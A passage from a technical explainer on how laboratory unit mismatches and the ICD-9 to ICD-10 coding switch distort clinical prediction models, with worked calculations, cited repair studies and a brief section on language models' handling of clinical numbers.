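| Calcium | 1 mmol/L = 4.0 mg/dL | 10.0 mg/dL = 2.5 mmol/L |
| Magnesium | 1 mmol/L = 2.43 mg/dL | 2.0 mg/dL = 0.82 mmol/L |
| Haemoglobin | 1 g/dL = 10 g/L | 14 g/dL = 140 g/L |
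| D-dimer | 1 ng/mL DDU ≈ 2 ng/mL FEU | 250 DDU ≈ 500 FEU |

The D-dimer row compares two units for the same fragment. Some laboratories report the weight of the fragment itself (D-dimer units, DDU), and others report the weight of the fibrinogen it came from (fibrinogen equivalent units, FEU), which is nearly twice as much. Both can appear in a record simply as ng/mL.

Published conversion factors can introduce errors. The UK Kidney Association's *Laboratory conversion factors* gives 0.011 for converting creatinine from µmol/L to mg/dL. This turns 132.6 µmol/L into 1.46 mg/dL instead of 1.50, which is 2.8% too low and reduces the MELD score by 0.27 points. The average difference between the two main creatinine methods is smaller, at 1.7%. The same list gives the bilirubin factor for mmol/L, which must be a mistake for µmol/L, so following it literally would produce a thousandfold error.

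Urea is also easy to convert wrongly. American laboratories report only the nitrogen in urea, as blood urea nitrogen. The MSD Manuals convert this from mg/dL to mmol/L by multiplying by 0.357, which is the same as dividing by 2.8. The British list also uses 2.8 but labels the substance "urea". Urea weighs 60 g per mole, of which 28 g is nitrogen, so a result for the whole molecule should be divided by 6.0. Dividing it by 2.8 instead gives 2.1 times the correct value.

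HbA1c needs an addition as well as a factor. *Measurement of HbA1c in multicentre diabetes trials* gives the formula:

HbA1c (%) = HbA1c (mmol/mol) / 10.929 + 2.15

An HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol is 6.5%, but 96 mmol/mol is 10.9%, not 13%. In the UK, mmol/mol became the clinical standard on 1 June 2011, so one patient's history can contain both 6.5 and 48 for the same blood sugar level.

Both unit systems remain in use partly because switching carries risk. An international protocol from 1989, *A Protocol for the Conversion of Clinical Laboratory data*, argued for uniform units and noted that laboratories had reported the heart drug digoxin in up to seven different units. It also noted that doctors in countries that had moved to molar units worried about misreading results.

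### How a wrong unit reaches a model

Many databases store the unit as text, and people and machines write the same unit in many ways. The documentation of lab2clean, an open-source package for cleaning laboratory data, lists variants such as "mg / dl" and "Mg/Dl". The µ in µg/L can be either of two characters that look identical on a screen but do not match when software compares them. Records from general practice also contain units such as "??", "77" and "NULL". Number formats also vary, so "1,060" means one thousand and sixty in the United States and 1.06 in Germany.

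Screens can hide units from the people who might notice an error. Luu and colleagues describe a view in a widely used health record system that lists results from several hospitals in a grid and, by default, shows a value's unit only when a doctor hovers over it. The two hospitals' D-dimer results could therefore appear side by side as 278.721 and 0.368.

Conversion software can also fail for only some samples. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure at a Chinese hospital. The analyser measured urine protein in mg/dL, and the laboratory's database multiplied each result by 0.01 to get g/L. When a sample exceeded the analyser's range, the analyser added the letter F to the result. The database could not read "456.56F" as a number and skipped the conversion. A staff member then deleted the F, and a pregnant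 woman's report showed 456.56 g/L.

Her doctor questioned the result because an earlier urine sample had contained 2.84 g/L. The laboratory repeated the measurement and got a result within 1% of the first, because the repeat had missed the conversion too. The sample fell within the analyser's range only after staff diluted it tenfold, and the result was then 5.30 g/L. The team reproduced the fault with diluted serum. The three samples with the most protein triggered the F and missed the conversion, while the most dilute sample was converted correctly. In normal use, the fault would therefore affect only the patients with the highest protein.

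Pooled data often lack units. Bradwell and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, report that units were missing from 41% of contributors' records in the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), a US database that combines records from many hospitals. *Curating a longitudinal research resource using linked primary care EHR data* reports that units were rare in the general practice records linked to UK Biobank, a large British research database.

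### The effect on different kinds of model

Suppose the recorded value is *k* times the value the model should receive. Then *k* is 88.4 when creatinine in µmol/L is read as mg/dL, and 1/18 when glucose in mmol/L is read as mg/dL.

When a unit change makes an input *k* times as large, its contribution to the linear predictor of a regression model that uses it untransformed also becomes *k* times as large. With a weight of 0.3 per mg/dL, a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL should contribute 0.45, but it contributes 39.8 when it arrives as 132.6 µmol/L, which puts the estimated risk at practically 100%. When *k* is much less than 1, the input contributes almost nothing. With a weight of 0.01 per mg/dL, a glucose of 180 mg/dL should contribute 1.8, but it contributes only 0.1 when it arrives as 10 mmol/L. If the correct linear predictor is −1, the estimated risk falls from 27% to 6%, so a patient with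 high blood sugar appears to be at low risk.

If the model uses the logarithm of the input, the error adds a constant:

β × ln(*k* × x) = β × ln(x) + β × ln(*k*)

Like a constant assay bias, this leaves the ranking intact if it affects everyone but moves the calibration intercept, here by β × ln(*k*).

Many machine-learning pipelines standardise each input by subtracting the mean of the development data and dividing by their standard deviation. If the mean creatinine was 1.2 mg/dL and the standard deviation 0.8, a result of 1.5 mg/dL becomes 0.4, but the same result in µmol/L, 132.6, becomes 164. A nearest-neighbour model will then compare the patient with those who had the highest creatinine in the development data, almost regardless of the other inputs. A support vector machine with the common Gaussian kernel scores patients by their similarity to the development patients. That similarity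 is practically zero at a value of 164, so every affected patient gets the same estimate.

Some pipelines recalculate the mean and standard deviation at each site. This cancels a unit error that affects all of a site's records, because *k* multiplies the value, the mean and the standard deviation alike. It also cancels the offset in HbA1c. But it removes real differences between sites too, so patients at a hospital with unusually sick people would appear, on average, as healthy as those elsewhere.

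If a decision tree trained on creatinine in mg/dL receives values in µmol/L, every value is above the highest split, so all patients end up in the leaf for severe kidney failure. If the units are swapped the other way, they all end up in the lowest leaf. Binned inputs behave similarly. In a model like the one for infection at the University of Michigan, which has five bins for each laboratory test, all the µmol/L results would fall in the last bin. One input alone cannot push the estimate to 100%, but that input no longer distinguishes one patient from another.

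### The liver score with unconverted results

MELD shows both effects because it uses logarithms and has limits. The table gives the score for the example patient, who has a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, a bilirubin of 2.0 mg/dL and an INR of 1.5.

| What happens to the result | Value in the formula | MELD score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct units | Creatinine 1.5 | 17.5 |
| Creatinine in µmol/L, cap of 4.0 applied | Creatinine 4.0 | 26.9 |
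| Creatinine in µmol/L, no cap | Creatinine 132.6 | 60.4 |
| Bilirubin in µmol/L | Bilirubin 34.2 | 28.2 |
| Creatinine already in mg/dL, divided by 88.4 | Creatinine 1.0 (lower limit) | 13.6 |

The uncapped score of 60 is the least dangerous of these errors, because transplant lists use a scale from 6 to 40 and someone would notice. The cap makes the error smaller but harder to spot, since a score of 27 is believable and would move the patient far up the list. If every creatinine at the hospital arrived in µmol/L, every patient would receive the 13.3 creatinine points given to someone on dialysis, and their scores would differ only by bilirubin and INR.

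The last row shows an unnecessary conversion. The resulting creatinine of 0.017 mg/dL is impossible, but the lower limit raises it to 1.0, so the score looks normal. At 13.6 points, the patient falls below the listing threshold of 15. A patient whose true creatinine is 4.0 would lose all 13.3 points that creatinine contributes to the score. A hospital can catch faults like these by running test patients with known scores through the deployed system.

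### Why small factors are harder to catch

Creatinine results in mg/dL and µmol/L hardly overlap. Most patients have values between 0.5 and 10 mg/dL, or between 44 and 884 µmol/L, so a few dozen results are enough to identify the unit.

Glucose values in mg/dL are 18 times those in mmol/L, so the plausible ranges in the two units overlap only at the extremes. A result of 25 without a unit could be either 25 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, or 25 mmol/L (450 mg/dL), which is dangerously high, and the two require opposite treatments.

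The ranges of D-dimer results in FEU and DDU overlap almost completely. Doctors commonly use a result below 500 ng/mL FEU to help rule out a blood clot. Suppose that patients with a clot have a median result of 2,500 ng/mL FEU and that the natural logarithms of their results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. About 5% of them have results below 500. If a laboratory reports in DDU and nobody converts the results, every value is half as large, so anyone with a true result below 1,000 FEU falls below 500. This happens to 18% of patients with a clot, which more than triples the number of missed clots. Nobody would notice the error from most of the results, because half of the patients with a clot still have values above 1,250, which look plausible.

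The error also resembles other problems. Halving every D-dimer looks the same as an assay that reads low or a hospital with healthier patients.

### When only some records are wrong

Comparing a site's average with those of other sites will reveal a fault that affects all of its records, but the average can look ordinary when the fault affects only 5% of them. Suppose 5% of the patients on a transplant list have the example patient's results and their creatinine arrives in µmol/L. Each gains 9.4 points, so the average score across the list rises by 0.47. An assay that reads 5% high for everyone would raise the average by the same amount without moving anyone ahead of other patients.

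The effect on ranking is easy to calculate for a model with one input. Let *p* be the share of records that are wrong, assume that the faults occur at random, and suppose that every wrong value is higher than every correct one. When the model compares a patient who has the outcome with one who does not, there are three possibilities:

- Both values are correct, and the model ranks the pair as well as before.
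- One value is wrong, and that patient ranks higher whether or not they have the outcome, so the model gets half of these pairs right.
- Both values are wrong. If the model caps the input, the patients tie, which counts as half right. If it has no cap, the model ranks them as well as before.

With a cap, the new c-statistic is 0.5 + (1 − *p*)² × (c − 0.5). Without one, it is c − 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (c − 0.5). For a model with an original c-statistic of 0.80, the results are:

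| Share of records wrong | c-statistic with cap | c-statistic without cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Without a cap, ranking is worst when half of the records are in the wrong unit and recovers completely when all of them are. A high c-statistic at one site therefore does not prove that its units are right. In a model with more inputs, the other inputs would reduce the loss.

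The faults in Xiao and colleagues' laboratory affected the patients with the most protein. These patients would have ranked near the top anyway, so the c-statistic might barely have changed. If the database had converted in the other direction, from g/L to mg/dL, the same fault would have made the sickest patients' results 100 times too low.

Mixed units do even more damage in the data used to build a model. If creatinine has a mean of 1.2 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 0.8 mg/dL, and a random 10% of the results are recorded in µmol/L, the recorded column shares only about 4% of its variance with the true values. A regression model that uses the column untransformed would show almost no link between creatinine and the outcome, and its developers might conclude that kidney function does not matter.

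### Repairing the data

The first step is to give every unit one spelling. Many projects use the Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM), a standard with a single code for each unit. The lab2clean package, for example, turns "10^3/uL", "10exp3/uL" and "10E3/uL" into the same code. It also reads numbers such as "1,060" according to the country the user specifies, or marks them for checking if the user specifies none.

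The next step is to choose a standard unit for each test and convert all results to it. A discussion among users of OMOP, a common layout for health databases, recommends doing this when a site loads its data and using the same target unit at every site (*Harmonizing measurement numeric values and units*). When lab2clean converts a creatinine of 0.70 mg/dL to 61.88 µmol/L, it also replaces the LOINC code, because LOINC has separate codes for mass and molar concentrations.

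Plausibility ranges then catch values that no patient could have, but a range wide enough to keep every real result may also admit many wrong ones. The lab2clean limit for creatinine is 120 mg/dL. If results in µmol/L arrive labeled mg/dL, the package flags only those from patients whose true creatinine is above 1.36 mg/dL. It flags the example patient's 132.6 but accepts a healthy person's 80. If the pipeline then deletes the flagged results, the patients with the worst kidney function appear to have had no test.

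Comparisons within one patient's record can find errors that a range check misses. The package flags a result that differs implausibly from the patient's previous one, or a total cholesterol that is no higher than the sum of two of its components. According to its documentation, such checks also flag real changes in a patient's condition.

The last step is to infer units that are missing or wrong. One approach, the system by Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson, corrects each record separately. It tries each possible correction and accepts it only if the new value falls in a range that covers nearly all known correct results. If two corrections pass, it chooses the one whose value is closer to the test's median. This works well when "g/dL" should read "mg/dL", because the candidate values differ a thousandfold.

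When the conversion factor between units is small, the median rule makes its mistakes on patients with abnormal results. Suppose that the median magnesium is 2.0 mg/dL and that a record without a unit could be in mg/dL or mmol/L. The rule would read numbers above 1.17 as mg/dL and numbers below it as mmol/L, because those readings are closer to the median. A severely deficient patient's result of 1.1 mg/dL would be read as 1.1 mmol/L, or 2.7 mg/dL, which would hide the deficiency. A high result of 1.5 mmol/L (3.6 mg/dL) would be read as 1.5 mg/dL, which is low.

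Comparing a whole batch of results avoids much of this problem. When a hospital's results for a test lacked units, the N3C team compared all of them with the pooled results of all hospitals, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Software can convert the batch from each candidate unit and keep the unit that gives the smallest gap. If magnesium is normally distributed with a mean of 2.0 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 0.3 mg/dL, the gap between results in mg/dL and the same results in mmol/L is about 0.99, so the right unit is obvious for the batch even though it is uncertain for a single patient.

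The method fails when a batch contains two units, and it works poorly for D-dimer. With the spread assumed above, the gap between FEU and DDU is only 0.27. A hospital that reports in the correct unit but whose patients have half the usual D-dimer level would produce the same gap.

### What the repair studies achieved

Bradwell and colleagues worked with 3.1 billion records from 55 institutions, covering more than 19,000 test definitions. They grouped similar definitions into 52 variables relevant to COVID-19 research, chose a canonical unit for each variable, and had clinicians review every conversion formula. They harmonised 88.1% of the values that had units and inferred a unit for 78.2% of the records that lacked one. Neither figure measures how often the inferred unit was right.

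N3C has since grown to 75 institutions and more than 11 billion laboratory rows. Hong, Laraway and colleagues explain in *Data Life Cycle*, a guide to the database, that the software now also replaces a stated unit when that unit is valid for the test but the distribution of the values contradicts it. This can help identify mislabelled feeds, which a search for missing units would not find.

The oncology study by Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson covered 428 tests from about 10 million patients. Its system raised the share of records with the correct unit from 73.1% to 99.7%, and the share with any unit from 92.7% to 99.8%. The number of tests with at least 99% correct units rose from 125 to 370, leaving 58 below that level.

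The starting figure of 73.1% overstates the danger to a model, because the system counts a unit as correct only if it is the preferred one. A platelet result in 10⁹/L counts as incorrect when the preferred unit is 10³/µL, although the number is the same in both. The final figure of 99.7% overstates the system's accuracy, because a record counts as correct once the system has assigned the preferred unit, even if it guessed wrongly. The researchers, who work for the company that owns the database, compared the distribution of the corrected values with that of known correct ones. That comparison would reveal a rule that is usually wrong, but not occasional mistakes.

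Even when 99.7% of units are correct, the same test can still appear in more than one unit. If a glucose result has a mass code but the unit mmol/L, the system changes the code to the molar one and leaves the number unchanged. A model developer would still have to merge the two glucose codes. The system logs every change with the original values, so users can reverse any correction.

De la Torre (2025), in *Scalable Unit Harmonization in Medical Informatics*, treated converting results to common units as a search problem. The data came from a US insurance database with 7.5 billion entries and about 30,000 combinations of test, specimen and unit. For each combination, the software searches a reference list for the matching entry, which gives the preferred unit and the conversion factor. A keyword search and a language model that compares meanings find the candidates, a second language model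 reorders them, and experts check the matches.

De la Torre measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 if the right entry comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. Searching by keywords alone scored 0.80, by meaning alone 0.53, and by both 0.88, with the right entry first for 83% of 17,243 queries. Reordering the results raised the score to 0.98, which means at least 96% of the right entries came first. The test left out over 12,000 combinations that had no candidate in the reference list. The search uses only names and labels, so it cannot detect when a laboratory has put the wrong label on a correct number.

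None of the three studies measured what the repair did to a prediction model's estimates.

### Language models and number formats

A language model reads a laboratory result as text, with the unit beside the number. The model doesn't apply a fixed scale, so it need not treat "132.6 µmol/L" as an extreme value. But it has to match each number with the right test and unit, and do any conversion itself.

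Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested part of this ability in 17 models. They wrote the vital signs of 200 patients, with one to 50 sets of measurements each, in three formats: structured data with named fields, a fixed sentence, and the varied style of real clinical notes. They report 1,624 cases, but the categories they list add up to 1,424. The models had to find a value, calculate with values, find the time of an extreme or threshold value, or count the measurements that met a condition.

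The table shows the percentage of correct answers with structured data and with note-style text for four of the models.

| Model | Finding | Calculating | Comparing | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 → 99 | 97 → 94 | 87 → 72 | 79 → 62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 → 96 | 97 → 93 | 95 → 83 | 83 → 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 → 89 | 61 → 66 | 18 → 26 | 16 → 21 |
| UltraMedical 8B | 90 → 66 | 67 → 43 | 27 → 19 | 31 → 15 |

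UltraMedical is a version of Llama 3.1 with extra medical training. It did better than Llama on three of the four tasks when the data were structured, but worse on all four when the data were written as note-style text. Another medical model, MediPhi, answered 22% of the calculation questions correctly with structured data, compared with 76% for the general model it came from. That comparison is not quite fair, because the general model ran with its reasoning mode on.

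Part of the drop with note-style text may come from errors in the test itself. The team checked 100 of the rewritten texts by hand and found 96 correct. If 4% of the measurements are wrong, a question that covers 20 of them has a 56% chance of including at least one error, which may make the expected answer wrong. Questions about a single value are much less likely to be affected, and GPT-5 lost only about one point on those.

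A controlled experiment on the counting questions, which changed the fixed sentence one feature at a time, gives clearer evidence. Abbreviating the vital signs' names and leaving out the units caused most of the errors, and doing both was worse than doing either alone. Changing the punctuation or the order of the measurements made almost no difference. The unit apparently helps a model tell which vital sign a number measures, as well as how large the value is.

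The benchmark contains no laboratory tests and no questions that require converting between mass and molar units, so it doesn't show whether a language model would give the same risk estimate for a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL and the equivalent 132.6 µmol/L. The newest model tested was GPT-5, and later models probably make fewer of these mistakes. A hospital can avoid depending on a model's arithmetic by converting each result to the canonical unit beforehand and writing the full test name and unit next to every number.

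## How the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 alters a model's inputs

A change of diagnosis codes can remove a model's input altogether, rather than distort its value as a unit error does. On 1 October 2015, American hospitals and doctors replaced ICD-9-CM, the US version of the ninth International Classification of Diseases, with ICD-10-CM for recording diagnoses. New records then contained none of the diagnosis codes that existing models used as inputs. Conversion tables can restore most of the old codes, but they don't ensure that staff apply the new codes as they applied the old ones.

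### The code systems and the tables between them

*Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) reports 14,567 valid ICD-9-CM codes in 2015 and 71,486 ICD-10-CM codes in 2017. Much of the growth is extra detail. For example, the number of codes for pregnancy and birth doubled, and ICD-10-CM has separate codes for the week of gestation. The switch was almost immediate. In the study's insurance claims, 99.8% of diagnoses in October 2015 already used ICD-10-CM, so hardly any visits have codes from both systems.

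The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention provides the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs), a pair of tables that link the two systems. One table runs from old codes to new ones and the other from new to old. The links take several forms:

- **One-to-one:** an old code has a single counterpart that no other old code shares. Ellis and colleagues put the share of ICD-9-CM codes with such a match at only 5%.
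- **One-to-many:** an old code has several possible counterparts, and the table cannot show which of them fits a particular patient.
- **Many-to-one:** several old codes share a counterpart, so conversion merges patients whom the old codes kept apart.
- **Combination:** one code in one system corresponds to two or more codes together in the other.

Many links are also flagged as approximate matches because the two codes differ somewhat in meaning. The two tables are not inverses of each other, so converting a code and then converting the result back can produce a different code.

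### One diagnosis in both directions

A coder using ICD-9-CM could record a patient's type 2 diabetes and low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia) as two separate codes, whereas ICD-10-CM has a single code for both.

| Original record | Codes in the record | Codes after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM, before the switch | 250.00 (diabetes without complication) and 251.2 (hypoglycaemia) | E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications) and E16.2 (hypoglycaemia) |
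| ICD-10-CM, after the switch | E11.649 (type 2 diabetes with hypoglycaemia, without coma) | 250.80 (diabetes with other specified manifestations) |

Converting the old record forward gives two reasonable codes, E11.9 and E16.2, but a coder in 2016 would probably have used E11.649. A model trained on converted records therefore learns weights for the first two codes and then receives a different one for the same patient. The conversion also turns every patient coded 250.00 into a type 2 patient (E11.9), although ICD-9-CM used 250.00 for diabetes of type 2 or of unspecified type.

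Converting the new record back to ICD-9 loses the hypoglycaemia, because 250.80 is also the counterpart of E11.69, the ICD-10-CM code for type 2 diabetes with other specified complications. The code 250.80 alone does not identify which of these patients had low blood sugar, and converting it forward again does not recover that information.

### What a missing code does to an estimate

Most models represent a diagnosis as an input that is 1 if the code is in the patient's record and 0 if it is not. When the code goes out of use, the input becomes 0 for everyone, and the model no longer adds its weight to the linear predictor. Suppose a logistic model has a weight of 0.7 for code 250.00, and a diabetic patient has a linear predictor of −1.5, which corresponds to a risk of 18%. Without the code, the linear predictor is −2.2 and the estimated risk is 10%. The model now underestimates risk for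 patients with diabetes, while its estimates for other patients do not change.

The software raises no error, because 0 is a valid value that normally means the patient does not have the condition. A decision tree sends every patient down the branch for people without the diagnosis. Replacing the identifier of a laboratory test or a charted item can cause the same silent failure.

The loss of discrimination depends on how much the model relies on codes. If a well-calibrated model's linear predictor is normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in patients with and without the outcome, the earlier formula for the c-statistic becomes:

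c = Φ(σ / √2)

A c-statistic of 0.80 corresponds to a σ of 1.19 and a variance of 1.42. If diagnosis codes supply a quarter of that variance and are independent of the other inputs within each outcome group, losing them lowers the c-statistic to 0.77. If they supply half, it falls to 0.72. In practice, other inputs can partly compensate for a missing code. A high glucose result, for example, still suggests diabetes, but the model's weight for glucose is too small because the developers estimated it alongside the diabetes code.

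Although the records changed overnight, a model's estimates may decline over months because many models count a diagnosis recorded at any time in the previous year. On 1 April 2016, a patient whose last diabetes visit was in May 2015 still had an ICD-9 code within that period, while a patient who first came in November 2015 had only an ICD-10 code. Two equally sick patients could therefore receive different estimates because of when they visited. By October 2016, the ICD-9 codes had fallen outside the one-year period for every patient.

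Models that use embeddings fail in another way. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a code, and the model learns it from the other codes in the same patients' records. A code that was not in the training vocabulary has no embedding, so the software usually replaces it with a general "unknown" entry. New codes for diabetes, a broken wrist and lung cancer then all have the same representation.

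### Diagnosis categories before and after the switch

Developers rarely use all 71,486 codes separately. Code grouping merges them into broader clinical categories, and the organisations that maintain the common grouping systems updated those systems for ICD-10-CM. If the updates had preserved the categories' meanings, the share of people in each category should have barely changed in October 2015.

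Ellis and colleagues tested this with 3.4 billion diagnoses from privately insured Americans under 65, recorded between 2010 and 2017. For each category, they counted the people with at least one matching diagnosis every month and measured any jump in October 2015, allowing for the existing trend and the season. They compared three grouping systems:

| Grouping system | Categories | Jump of at least 20% in October 2015 |
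|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) disease chapters | 19 | 0 |
| HHS-HCC, which the US government uses to adjust payments to insurers | 127 | 20 (16%) |
| Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), which researchers and insurers use | 282 | 46 (16%) |

The largest jumps came from decisions about which categories the new codes belonged in. The monthly heart attack rate in the HHS-HCC system rose by 132%, mainly because the government had begun to include non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a common type of heart attack, in the heart attack category. CCS already included it, and its heart attack rate stayed about the same. The frequency of a "heart attack" input at the same hospital could therefore more than double or barely change, depending on the grouping software.

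The switch to ICD-10 can move patients between categories, and diabetes is an example. In HHS-HCC, the rate of diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92%, from 27.5 to about 53 people per 10,000, while diabetes without complications fell by 19%, from 116.8 to about 94. The total hardly changed, from about 144 to 147. HHS-HCC counts the new combined code for diabetes with hypoglycaemia as a complication, whereas two separate ICD-9-CM codes were not necessarily counted as one.

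The clinical review covered only diabetes, heart disease and pregnancy, so it does not explain every jump. The team also applied the 2017 version of the HHS-HCC software to all eight years of data. The inputs to a model that ran on older software could have changed differently, although a check with the 2015 version gave broadly similar results.

Some changes continued after October 2015. Staff seldom used certain detailed codes until 2017. By December 2017, 24% of HHS-HCC categories and 22% of CCS categories differed by at least 20% from the level projected from their earlier trend. A developer who adjusted a model in early 2016 would have missed part of the change.

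### Coding habits at different hospitals

If the tables captured every change, a group of equivalent old and new codes should have been about as common after the switch as before it. Nelson, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked this at the US Veterans Administration, a national system of hospitals and clinics, in *Are ICD codes reliable for observational studies?* They grouped all codes that the GEMs link, directly or through other codes, into clusters, so they didn't have to choose between a code's several counterparts.

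The team then trained models on the years before the switch to predict how often staff would use each cluster, and compared the predictions with actual use. The inputs included the numbers of visits, laboratory tests and prescriptions, so the models could allow for a real rise in illness. In a preliminary analysis, use of 323 of the 687 most common clusters (47%) differed from the prediction by more than four standard deviations in the first week.

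That percentage probably exaggerates the practical problem. A change of four standard deviations is large relative to the usual week-to-week variation, but it can be a small percentage change for a common diagnosis in a very large health system. The first week of a new code system is also unusual. The manual review is more informative. Reviewers found problematic changes in 66% of a random sample of clusters, and 37% had no apparent explanation. The pattern also varied widely between locations, so a single national correction factor for each code would leave errors at individual hospitals.

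Diagnosis coding can also differ greatly between hospitals without any switch. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2023) compared 59,298 admissions to a children's hospital in Toronto with 24,639 children's admissions at Stanford in California. It identified patients with seven conditions, such as anaemia and a high potassium level (hyperkalaemia), once by diagnosis code and once by blood test result.

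Stanford's patients had the diagnosis codes more often, with odds ratios of 2.2 for neutropenia (a shortage of certain white blood cells) and 18.4 for hyperkalaemia. If 0.5% of Toronto admissions had a hyperkalaemia code, an odds ratio of 18.4 would mean about 8.5% at Stanford. Laboratory results were more similar at the two hospitals, so differences in patients' health do not explain the gap. Payment rules may contribute, since American hospitals use diagnosis codes to justify their bills.

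Undercoding can make a model underestimate risk. Suppose that 10% of patients at both hospitals have a condition, that their risk of the outcome is 30%, and that everyone else's risk is 10%. Hospital A records the code for 80% of patients with the condition and hospital B for 20%. A model built at hospital A estimates a risk of 30% for patients with the code and 10.4% for those without it. At hospital B, it underestimates the average risk only slightly, at 10.8% instead of 12%. But 8% of hospital B's patients have the condition without the code, and the model estimates their risk at about a third of its true value.

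### How models performed across the switch

*AI Gone Astray* (2022) describes an attempt to reproduce two commercial models for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Neither Epic, a large supplier of health record software, nor Dascena had released its model. The team trained new models on MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, using each company's published list of inputs.

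Over the years that the database covers, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.20 with Epic's inputs, which include diagnosis codes, and by 0.02 to 0.05 with Dascena's more stable inputs. Retraining the Epic-style models without the codes shrank the fall by 0.15. This is strong evidence that reliance on codes caused most of the loss, because the patients and hospital were the same in both versions. The result does not show how Epic's own model performed, since hospitals may have retrained it. A smaller fall also does not guarantee better predictions overall, because a model without codes lacks their information from the start.

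Grouping the codes did not fully solve the problem in the same database. Fernández-Narro (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, merged the old and new codes into common chapters and used them, together with age, sex and ethnic group, to predict death in hospital for 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019. The study trained a separate model on each year and tested it on every year. Random forests and gradient boosting both did worse when the training and test years were on opposite sides of the switch. The death rate remained stable, so it cannot be the reason.

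Whole chapters had changed in frequency, with diagnoses of circulatory disease becoming less common and the chapter for symptoms and abnormal findings becoming more common. Ellis and colleagues found no large jump in any disease chapter, which may seem to conflict with this result, but Fernández-Narro's model also used procedure codes. Most of the old procedure chapters corresponded to a single new one, "Medical and Surgical", which the study had to divide into 13 parts. Grouping codes into broad chapters can protect a model only if both systems divide medicine in roughly the same way.

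Several features of the study make the size of the effect uncertain. MIMIC-IV hides exact dates, so an admission may be up to a year away from its assigned year, though repeating the analysis with three-year periods did not change the main conclusions. The study also reports a statistically significant match between the years when the data changed and the years when performance changed. That test adds little, because any two processes that shift once near the middle of a 12-year period will appear to match. The models also used diagnoses from the same admission, many of which hospitals assign at discharge. A model that makes its estimate earlier would have fewer codes to rely on and might lose less performance.

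### Detail and stability

Kansal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Diagnosis Code Grouping Method on Clinical Prediction Model Performance*, compared four ways of grouping diagnosis codes, from broad to fine: the Elixhauser system, which has a few dozen categories of chronic illness; CCS; shortened ICD-9-CM codes; and full ICD-9-CM codes. A patient is more likely to stay in the same group after a coding switch if the group is broad, because their detailed code can change without moving them out of it. However, a model that uses broad groups gives everyone in a group the same weight.

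The diabetes figures from Ellis and colleagues can illustrate both effects. Suppose the true risk of an outcome is 16% for patients whom ICD-9 classed as having chronic complications and 6% for other diabetic patients. Before the switch, a model with both categories estimates each group's risk correctly. Afterwards, about 25 of every 147 diabetic patients have moved into the complications category. If their true risk is still 6%, the model now estimates it at 16%, which produces a flip rate of 17% among diabetic patients at a decision threshold of 10%.

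A model with one category for all diabetes would predict a risk of about 8% for every diabetic patient before and after the switch, so nobody would cross the threshold. But it would also miss the 19% of diabetic patients whose risk was 16%. The broad category is better only if the model has other inputs, such as kidney function, that distinguish these patients.

Kiser, in *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability*, measured the trade-off between two health systems in Utah, the University of Utah and Intermountain Healthcare. The models detected infections after surgery from diagnoses, laboratory tests and medications recorded up to 30 days after the operation. The data ran from July 2014 to August 2017, so they included both code systems. Only 57% of the 7,708 ICD codes used at the University of Utah also appeared in Intermountain's records, while all 287 CCS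 groups appeared in both.

Kiser trained one set of models on detailed inputs and another on grouped ones, using 70% of the University of Utah's 5,775 operations. The table gives the AUROC on the remaining 30% and on Intermountain's 15,434 operations.

| Infection | Detailed inputs, Utah → Intermountain | Grouped inputs, Utah → Intermountain |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical site infection | 0.906 → 0.763 | 0.904 → 0.833 |
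| Pneumonia | 0.953 → 0.683 | 0.994 → 0.973 |
| Sepsis | 0.964 → 0.890 | 0.948 → 0.883 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.898 → 0.886 | 0.936 → 0.929 |

Grouping improved the AUROC at Intermountain for three of the four infections. For sepsis, the grouped model's AUROC fell less but still ended slightly lower, because it started lower. The pneumonia result is the most dramatic but the least reliable, since the University of Utah had only 44 cases, of which about 13 would have been in its test data. Grouping also covered medications and laboratory tests. In a separate analysis of surgical site infection, grouping only the diagnosis codes reduced the fall in AUROC by 0.049, compared with 0.072 for grouping everything.

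Using only the detailed codes that both systems shared was less dependable than grouping codes. It worked almost as well for pneumonia and slightly better for sepsis, but it increased the drop in performance for urinary tract infection. It also requires developers to know the other hospital's codes in advance.

The sepsis models also had a problem that the AUROC does not measure. With detailed inputs, the model still ranked patients well at Intermountain, but its decision threshold no longer worked. Its F1 score fell from 0.469 at the University of Utah to 0.050 at Intermountain, where 2.6% of patients had sepsis and flagging every patient would produce the same score. Grouping raised the F1 score only to 0.092, so a hospital would have had to recalibrate either model before using it.

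Kiser also cites a comparison by Rasmy and colleagues of several ways to represent diagnoses. CCS groups gave the lowest AUROC and a more detailed medical vocabulary gave the highest, but the comparison did not include an outside hospital. The two results are compatible because detail can help a model where it was built and harm it elsewhere.

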